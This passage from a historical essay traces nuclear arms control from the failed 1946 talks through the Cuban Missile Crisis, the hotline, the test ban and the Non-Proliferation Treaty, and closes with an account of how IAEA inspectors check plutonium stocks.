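At the same time, only very wide access would have reassured American officials, because they knew so little about Soviet industry and because even a few hidden bombs would have been decisive if everyone else had disarmed. The Commission's majority wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member country. The consultants had tried to reduce the access needed by reserving dangerous activities for the Authority, so that inspectors would only have to find an illegal mine or plant. Even that required geologists and surveys across the whole of Soviet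 territory. The United States also had something to hide, since full disclosure would have revealed to Stalin how few American bombs there were.

The trade-off also explains why the order of the stages was so hard to settle. Inspection was dangerous to the Soviet Union mainly because the United States was armed. Destroying the American bombs first, as Gromyko wanted, would have raised b but left Washington relying on an unverified Soviet promise. Baruch's order protected the United States but left the Soviet Union exposed throughout the transition. The gap between a and b would have been narrower if the Americans had stopped production and put their fissile material under joint guard on the day the first geologists arrived in Russia. Some gap would have remained because the material would still have been on American soil, where the government could take it back.

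### Would a fairer or earlier offer have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and that removing one or two would not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have saved the talks. They think success required something much more drastic, such as equal military strength, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or Stalin's death in late 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

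Other writers put more of the blame on the American offer. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), an article for a Los Alamos journal, includes Oppenheimer among the critics. He wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but that Americans should also ask why they had failed. He blamed them for working through United Nations committees when they could have approached the Soviet leaders directly, as Stimson had recommended in 1945. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version.

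Wu identifies a missed opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators could have asked which cases those were, which might have moved the argument away from the veto. Wu blames Baruch for this failure, although Baruch had resigned by then. Wu also discusses the historian Joseph Lieberman's suggestion that Moscow might have accepted some inspectors if Washington had recognized Soviet control of Eastern Europe, but considers it impossible to prove.

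A fairer offer in June 1946 could have kept the veto, set a date for ending bomb production and matched each Soviet disclosure with an American one. Those terms would have met the Soviets' public complaints, but they would not have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb or his objection to foreign inspectors. Congress would not have approved an agreement without inspectors, so Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right about 1946.

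But "overdetermined" suggests that the causes were more separate than they were. In the same recollection, Gromyko said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin refused partly because he read the Americans correctly, as they had read him when they chose to be cautious. Stalin never faced a president who was really prepared to disarm, so we can't know how he would have responded to one.

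An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have had a somewhat better chance. Bohr proposed one in 1944, before Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up his program and before the quarrels over Iran and most of Eastern Europe. The offer would have disclosed little, since Soviet spies had already revealed the existence of the American project. But there is no evidence that Stalin would have let foreign inspectors into the country in 1944, and without them the two sides would soon have faced the same trade-off. International control required the weaker power to expose itself before it could defend itself, and the stronger power to give up its advantage while it still expected that advantage to last.

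The Soviet program continued throughout the talks. Its scientists had information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies, as well as the Smyth Report, the official American history of the bomb project, which the United States published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Many policymakers in Washington were so confident in the American monopoly that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Truman announced the test on 23 September. By then the United States had more than a hundred bombs.

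## 1949 to 1962: the arms race and the Cuban Missile Crisis

With no agreement in place when the American monopoly ended, the United States and the Soviet Union both built bigger weapons. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955. In August 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A missile could reach the other country in about half an hour, compared with many hours for a bomber, and commanders could not call it back as they could a bomber.

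By 1962 the United States had 25,540 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union 3,346, according to the sociologist Andreas Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025). President Dwight Eisenhower had thought it too expensive to match the Soviet army in Europe, so he threatened to answer even a conventional attack with all-out nuclear war. The American war plan for late 1962 is still secret, but historians estimate that it called for about 3,500 weapons. The weapons were, on average, more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

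The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to hide how far his country was behind the United States. In 1957 he boasted that it was turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By then American spy satellites were showing that the United States was ahead, and in October 1961 Kennedy's government said so publicly. Khrushchev's bluff had encouraged the Americans to build faster, and once they had exposed it he needed a quick way to catch up.

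Both governments made some attempts to reach agreements. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air, but Khrushchev regarded it as spying. In 1958 the two countries and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organization CNA, classes Open Skies as a failure and the pause in testing as a partial success that later failed.

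### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower also returned to the idea of an international atomic agency. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers regularly contribute uranium and fissile material from their stocks to such an agency. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The nuclear powers would not have to let inspectors into their weapons plants, and each contribution would leave them with less material for bombs.

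Little of this survived the negotiations. In April 1956 Wadsworth, the head of the American delegation, described the new agency's draft statute to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (1956). Under the draft, the pool of material would exist only if the nuclear powers later agreed among themselves to contribute. Countries that took the agency's help would have to accept safeguards, including accounts of their fissile material, inspections and controls on plutonium extraction. Other nuclear trade would come under safeguards only if the countries involved asked for them. The only specific duty of every member was to pay a small share of the administrative budget.

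India thought even these safeguards went too far. It objected to accounting for the ordinary uranium it received and to sending the agency any plutonium it could not use in approved projects.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It was far weaker than the authority the American consultants had designed in 1946, because it left mines and plants under national control and had no power over the American, Soviet or British bomb programs. This weakness was probably why governments could agree to it. Wadsworth advised Dulles to judge the Soviet delegation's helpfulness in light of how little the statute required of the main suppliers. Atoms for Peace gave research reactors and training to countries that had neither, which increased the number of places that needed inspection.

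### The danger of a war by mistake

Wohlstetter thought that the United States had drawn the wrong lesson from Sputnik when it rushed to match Soviet missiles, because only forces that can survive an attack deter one. A single old atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete bomber, might destroy many new jets and missiles. American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, though many Americans believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air, ready for combat.

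The Air Force tried to protect its bombers by getting them off the ground faster. By October 1957, its Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert, according to historian Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019). Wohlstetter had recommended a "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers took off on a warning, flew to a set point and went on to their targets only if they received a further order. He accepted that they would sometimes take off on false alarms.

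When Dulles heard about the procedure in April 1958, he asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and fire first. That month Gromyko, by then foreign minister, cited a press report that American bombers had already taken off because meteors and birds had appeared on radar. If Soviet bombers took off at the same time, he said, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other had started a war.

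Schelling was studying the same problem that year. He compared it to a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a false alarm raises one side's chance of attacking by one percentage point. The other side notices, and its own chance rises by k points. The first side's chance then rises by another k² points, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total increase across both sides is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1−k) points, which is two points when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the fear keeps growing until someone attacks or something outside the cycle stops it. The value of k depends largely on how much each side would gain by striking first, so forces that can survive an attack keep it low.

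Wilson traces this reasoning to Schelling's early training as an economist, when he built models of how a change in spending spreads through an economy. In those models, a stable system settles after a shock. Wilson also argues that Wohlstetter and others took up the word "stability" to justify plans for bases and alerts that they already favored. That is a good reason to be suspicious when officials call a weapon stabilizing, but it does not refute the argument, which depends on whether forces exposed to attack give each side a reason to strike first.

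### Why enemies might agree to limits

If the main danger was a war that neither side wanted, the two sides had a reason to negotiate even while they remained enemies. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, proposed agreements to make each side's retaliatory force more secure and less prone to accidents. Schelling compared the standoff to an exchange of hostages. On this view, a missile that could destroy a city but not another missile was safer for both sides, because it gave neither a reason to strike first.

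Contrary to the usual view, a higher limit on missiles can be safer than a lower one, as Schelling (1980) explains in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, the attacker can fire one at each target and leave only about 100. To leave that few when both sides have 400, the attacker would need two for each target, or 800, twice what it has. With 800 on each side, it would need 2,400. However, a war fought with the larger forces would be worse.

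Schelling and Morton Halperin, a younger colleague at Harvard, made the general case for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They gave it three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the cost and risk of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. As Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) explains, they did not think arms control required fewer weapons or even a signed treaty. One government could hold back and see whether the other did the same. They thought arms control should serve much the same aims as military strategy, and did not propose disarmament as the end state.

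This approach avoided some of the obstacles that had defeated the 1946 plan. Neither side had to give up its weapons or trust an international authority to protect it. Secure forces also made inspection less dangerous to the country inspected. But the approach left thousands of weapons in place and depended on governments being able to control them in a crisis.

### The crisis of October 1962

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the nuclear historian Robert Norris counts only about 42 Soviet missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The United States had up to 182 that could reach the Soviet Union, and many more bombers. Medium-range missiles in Cuba would partly offset this disadvantage until the Soviet Union had built more long-range ones. The Soviet Union already lived with American missiles in Turkey,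 and Khrushchev thought Kennedy should accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had reason to want protection, because the United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and had tried to assassinate him.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He had publicly warned in September against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy's advisers that the missiles barely changed the military balance and called them "a domestic political problem". Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, agreed in private that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing.

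At first Kennedy and most of his advisers favored air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold back the story, which gave him and his advisers a week to think without public pressure. Hellman notes that Kennedy's staff prepared a speech announcing that American aircraft had bombed the missile sites. Kennedy instead chose a blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He announced it on 22 October and warned that he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on the United States.

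Khrushchev turned back some of his ships, but work on the missile sites continued while American troops gathered for an invasion. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to contain or stop it". He offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second offer, which also required the Americans to remove their missiles from Turkey.

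Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They knew that the missiles in Turkey were obsolete but feared that removing them under pressure would make allies doubt American promises. Kennedy thought he could hardly explain a war fought to keep them. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove them, as long as Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove his missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Only a handful of Kennedy's advisers knew that he had agreed to the trade.

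### What the leaders did not control

Glaeser argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev both began to lose control of their forces once those forces left their bases and prepared to fight. In peacetime, soldiers follow routines and answer to distant superiors, but in a crisis they are tired and frightened, their communications are worse, and the officer beside them has more influence over them than the one in the capital. Each leader saw this happening on his own side but tended to assume that the other side's troops were acting deliberately.

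On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The Soviet commander there had ordered his men not to fire without his approval, but he was ill and his deputies could not reach him. They expected an invasion at any moment and knew that bombers often follow reconnaissance planes. Many of Kennedy's advisers took the attack as a sign that Khrushchev no longer wanted to negotiate. Military advisers urged Kennedy to bomb the site, but he refused.

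On the same day another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had flown to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters chased him for about 300 miles. The US Air Force sent fighters from Alaska to protect him, and because of the alert they carried nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes how each pilot flew alone and could have fired without help. Maultsby had been over Soviet territory for more than an hour and a half before McNamara learned that the plane was missing. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the U-2 for a bomber.

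### Submarine B-59

The most famous near miss of that day happened at sea. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, and the Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. (Lewis and colleagues say each carried three. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says each carried one, which matches a Soviet plan from September 1962.) American ships trapped one submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice explosives as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it apparently never reached the captains. B-59 had been underwater for days, its batteries were nearly flat, and some of the crew had fainted from the heat. It surfaced that evening.

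Accounts of what happened next differ. In the best-known version, told by the radio intelligence officer Vadim Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper as the explosives went off and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Lewis and colleagues add that three senior officers had to agree to launch it, and that Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine group, persuaded Savitsky to wait. After a 2002 conference in Havana made the story famous, newspapers such as the Lawrence Journal-World, in *Papers*, quoted the archive's director as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

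In the archive's later account, the critical moment came after B-59 surfaced. American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their guns close to the boat. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

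Much of this account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. None of the men who described Savitsky's order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but when he spoke publicly in 1997 he said only that a captain in that position might have dived and used his weapons. He did not mention his own part, and he was angry that the story had come out. Several crew members supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, so he probably did. The evidence that three officers formally voted, with only Arkhipov voting against, is much weaker.

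### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

The evidence for an American near-launch is weaker still. John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, says crews on Okinawa received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. In his account, an officer doubted the order because most targets were outside the Soviet Union, and sent two armed men to stop another crew from launching. A major then canceled the order. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, brought the claim to a wide audience.

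For *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, Stars and Stripes interviewed six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa missile sites during the crisis. All disputed the story, and one pointed out that a mechanic would not have known the targets. Air Force historians found no record of the event. A Japanese news agency had said that an unnamed member of Bordne's crew confirmed it, but this man told Stars and Stripes that he first heard of a launch order from Bordne, decades later. The political scientist Scott Sagan cautions that a missing record would not settle the matter, because armed services sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Glaeser includes the incident as an example of a local officer preventing disaster but acknowledges that no document supports it. Without better evidence, it should not count as a known near miss.

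### The warheads Washington did not know about

An invasion of Cuba was probably the most likely route to nuclear war. The American plan called for several days of bombing and then a landing by more than 90,000 troops. Officials in Washington did not know that the Soviet forces had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, some of them intended for use against a landing. There were also 36 warheads for the longer-range missiles in vans near the launch sites, though the officials thought that none had arrived.

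McNamara, who learned about the short-range weapons in 1992, later said that the invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire" and that the United States would have had to respond in kind. He may have been too certain. According to Norris, Soviet participants said that the commander in Cuba at first had permission to use the weapons if the Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow, but that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech on 22 October. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev ever gave that permission. One Soviet commander in Cuba, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), said that only madmen could unleash a nuclear war. Even so, the troops had the weapons and might not have followed their orders once American bombs were falling.

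Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. He made this estimate without knowing about the short-range weapons or the submarine's torpedo, both of which made a war more likely to turn nuclear. But he knew better than anyone how far he was willing to go to avoid a war.

Glaeser thinks Kennedy would probably have ordered the invasion if Khrushchev had not backed down. Both American parties had spent years competing to sound tougher on communism, and the Republicans had made Cuba an issue in that autumn's congressional elections. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, provided some evidence against this view in 1987, when he revealed that the president had prepared another way out. If the private offer failed, the secretary-general of the United Nations would publicly propose the trade of missiles and Kennedy could then accept it, though nobody knows whether he would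 have.

Glaeser's point about control also raises a problem for the strategists' remedy, because the forces that gave an enemy the least reason to attack could also be the hardest for a leader to control. To survive a surprise attack, a retaliatory force has to spread out, stay ready and be able to act even if the capital is destroyed. Submarine crews and pilots must therefore be physically able to fire, whatever the rules on permission. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that scattering weapons and decentralizing control over them would increase the danger of accidents.

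### What the two governments concluded

After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid another. They had exchanged vital messages slowly and had resorted to public radio, so in 1963 they agreed on a direct communications link. They also agreed that year to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy blamed hard-liners in both capitals for pushing events towards war. Glaeser considers that explanation incomplete, because American hard-liners were appealing to what many voters already believed.

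Soviet leaders also concluded that they had been too weak, and over the rest of the decade they built enough long-range missiles to catch up. Americans drew a different lesson, partly because Kennedy hid the concession he had made. He denied the trade even to Eisenhower and Truman. He also let friendly journalists praise his firmness and accuse Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting to appease the Soviets by trading missiles. The public therefore learned that Khrushchev had backed down under pressure, but not that a deal had helped him do so.

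The crisis continued for Khrushchev after 28 October. He had planned to leave the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba and eventually give them to Castro, since the Americans had not asked about them. Within about ten days he decided Castro could not be trusted with them. His deputy Anastas Mikoyan told Castro of the decision in a tense four-hour meeting in Havana on 22 November. The last warheads left Cuba by ship on 1 December, and American intelligence had never detected them there.

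## 1963 to 1970: the hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The measures that followed the Cuban missile crisis were far more modest than the plans of 1946. Each dealt with a specific problem, and none required either superpower to give up any weapons.

### The hotline

Slow communication was the easiest problem to fix. Both governments had included faster communications in the draft disarmament treaties they published in 1962, but Moscow would not separate this from the rest of its program. In December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a direct link that the two countries could adopt separately. They signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*.

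The hotline was a telegraph cable that carried written text. It ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to a history of codebreaking quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organization. Each government promised to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. Both sides worried that the link might not survive an accident or attack, so in 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits.

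A hotline would have saved Kennedy and Khrushchev many hours in October 1962, but it would not have helped the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, who had lost contact with his own superiors.

### Coded locks

Kennedy had begun to deal with unauthorized use before the crisis. The United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, some for allied forces to use in a war. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted to guard against "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there was a plan to fit them with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of 6 June 1962 committed the government to buying locks for all the weapons it had placed or would place with NATO commands.

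An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so Washington wanted Moscow to adopt similar locks. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

The order covered only weapons for NATO commands. It did not apply to the nuclear missiles on the fighters sent to protect Maultsby over Alaska that October. American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War, because the navy wanted its crews to be able to retaliate even if an attack had killed everyone who knew the codes.

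### The test ban

The original aim was to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that such a ban could be policed with a network of monitoring stations and, where necessary, inspections. Instruments outside a country can detect explosions in the air, under water or in space. But a small underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites each year.

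Khrushchev often argued that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would be spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By March 1963 Kennedy was describing the dispute as one between seven visits and three, which made it sound close to a settlement. But in July Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would not accept even one. Kimball and Boese (2003) report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

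The test ban talks illustrate the transparency–security trade-off. The Americans needed several on-site inspections a year to detect cheating underground, but Khrushchev would accept none. Tests above ground could be detected without inspections, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished the treaty in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963.

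In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev refused. Kimball and Boese attribute his later change of position to the missile crisis and public anger over radioactive fallout. The record 178 tests that the nuclear powers carried out in 1962 probably also helped, because they reduced the need for more tests in the atmosphere.

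Kennedy won the American military chiefs' support for the test ban by promising them an aggressive program of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. Once the most visible explosions had stopped, the public put less pressure on governments to ban the rest.

### A common interest in fewer nuclear states

Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would make it harder for more countries to get the bomb. In March 1963 he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963).

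Four nuclear states form six pairs that could fight each other, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would not be enemies, but each hostile pair would need forces that could survive an attack, reliable warning systems and some way to talk in a crisis.

The test ban did not stop China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Washington had worried most about China getting the bomb, and Moscow about West Germany. After the Chinese test, both also feared that one new nuclear state would lead its neighbors to follow. In January 1965, a committee that President Lyndon Johnson had appointed under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, advised Johnson to put strong pressure on other countries, including close allies, to join a nonproliferation treaty.

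The main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Its American supporters hoped it would satisfy allies who wanted more say in their own defense, but the Soviets saw it as a step towards a German bomb. Johnson gradually dropped the plan. McNamara offered the allies a committee in which their defense ministers could discuss nuclear plans, and by mid-1966 the Soviet ambassador was indicating that his government could accept both the committee and the American weapons already in Germany. That November the American and Soviet governments agreed on the text of what became Article I.

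CNA gives three reasons for this success: neither side gained an advantage, both were thinking about dangers years ahead, and cheating would have been hard to hide. The third reason holds for the agreement about NATO, because nobody could have hidden a multinational fleet, but not for the promises other countries would make under the treaty, which needed inspectors.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over weapons that only the United States had and the Soviet Union was determined to get. Twenty years later, the Soviet Union had its own arsenal, and the two governments were bargaining mainly over other countries' weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either of them to give up warheads or open its weapons plants to the other. Inspectors would go to countries without bombs, where they could do little to help one superpower attack the other. CNA calls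 the treaty "a conspiracy of sorts" between rivals, directed especially at their own allies.

### What the treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. France and China did not join until 1992. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* contains the full text.

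Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other countries make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them. Both articles cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear member cannot build a nuclear explosive even for a peaceful use such as mining. India, which never joined, described its first test in 1974 as a peaceful explosion.

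Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. Before the treaty, a country had to accept them only for projects and materials covered by a particular arrangement. Members also promise not to supply non-nuclear states with nuclear material, or equipment designed to make it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to admit inspectors, though all have volunteered some facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

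In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation in developing it. It does not forbid enrichment or plutonium extraction, the activities the 1946 consultants most wanted to remove from national control. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Article X allows a member to leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The member makes that judgment itself. A state can therefore accumulate plutonium legally under Article IV, with inspectors present, and then withdraw. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long a well-prepared state would then need to make the metal parts of a bomb:

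| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

The 1946 consultants had wanted other countries to have a year or more of warning. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that already had separated plutonium could finish the metal parts of a weapon in that time, although it would still need to assemble the weapon.

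### How inspectors account for plutonium

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear safeguards in a plan to restrict the chips used to train AI, but participants in a 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that an agency like the IAEA would suit AI.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) points out that a bomb can be made with less, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for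 the extra inspections.

Inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over a set period, they calculate:

unexplained loss = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, extracts another 250 kg from spent fuel and ships out 240 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If the staff find only 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in the equipment, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

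The IAEA expects measurement errors at plants that extract plutonium to have a standard deviation of about 1%. For the 250 kg passing through this plant, that is 2.5 kg, so a 3 kg gap is unremarkable. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, a theft must be about 3.3 standard deviations for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is just over 8 kg, or about one significant quantity.

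A larger plant is much harder to check. Japan's Tokai plant separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, about as much as the plant in the example, according to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. But Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tons a year, a capacity that *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* also reports. One percent of that is 80 kg, so inspectors using the accounts alone could reliably detect only a loss of about 260 kg or more, which is over thirty significant quantities.

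Monthly accounts would reduce that to about 22 kg for a theft in a single month, but a government could take a little each month. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design. Critics doubt that this is enough. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits safeguards specialist Marvin Miller's earlier argument that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at plants that handle plutonium in loose form. Miller also thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals.

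Tokai shows how hard it can be to interpret an unexplained loss. In January 2003 Japanese government scientists reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. In April the government blamed a calculation error and reduced its estimate of the gap to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That was less than 1% of the 6.9 tons the plant had extracted, but more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA was confident that nobody had diverted any material and was working with the operators to improve measurements, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

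In an earlier case at Tokai, about 70 kg of missing plutonium was still in the building, where it had collected as dust inside 17 sealed work cabinets on a fuel production line, according to the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A loss on paper is a reason for inspectors to look further, but it is not proof of theft. Theft can also go unnoticed when the books balance, if the amount taken is smaller than the measurement error.

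### How much did the treaty achieve?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the treaty achieved less than the difference suggests. Kennedy was describing a possibility while arguing for a test ban, and many countries that could have built a bomb had not decided to.

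The Gilpatric Committee named seven countries that the United States should press to join a treaty, and their later choices provide a better test, though a small one. France already had the bomb. Of the other six, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Egypt joined and still have no nuclear weapons, while India and Israel stayed out and built them. This is what we would expect if the treaty worked, but also if governments joined when they had already decided they could do without the bomb.

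American protection probably mattered more for West Germany and Japan. Both could have built nuclear weapons and had powerful nuclear-armed neighbors, but they also had American troops on their territory and an American promise to defend them. Sweden, which had no such promise, worked towards a bomb for years before giving up, partly because of the cost and partly because many Swedes opposed it.

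Signing the treaty did not always end a government's interest in the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both secretly worked towards nuclear weapons afterwards, and it took American pressure to stop them. South Korea depended on American troops, so a threat to withdraw them was serious.

The treaty probably helped most with countries that were willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbors did too. Safeguards gave them some assurance that their neighbors were complying, and the treaty made a secret weapons program a violation that other countries could act on. The superpowers could also defend their pressure on allies more easily by pointing to a rule that most countries had accepted. But without the alliances and the pressure, several of the most capable countries might not have joined, or might not have kept their promises.

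### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that inspectors had been visiting. Before the war, inspectors had accounted for the declared material correctly but had little authority to look elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

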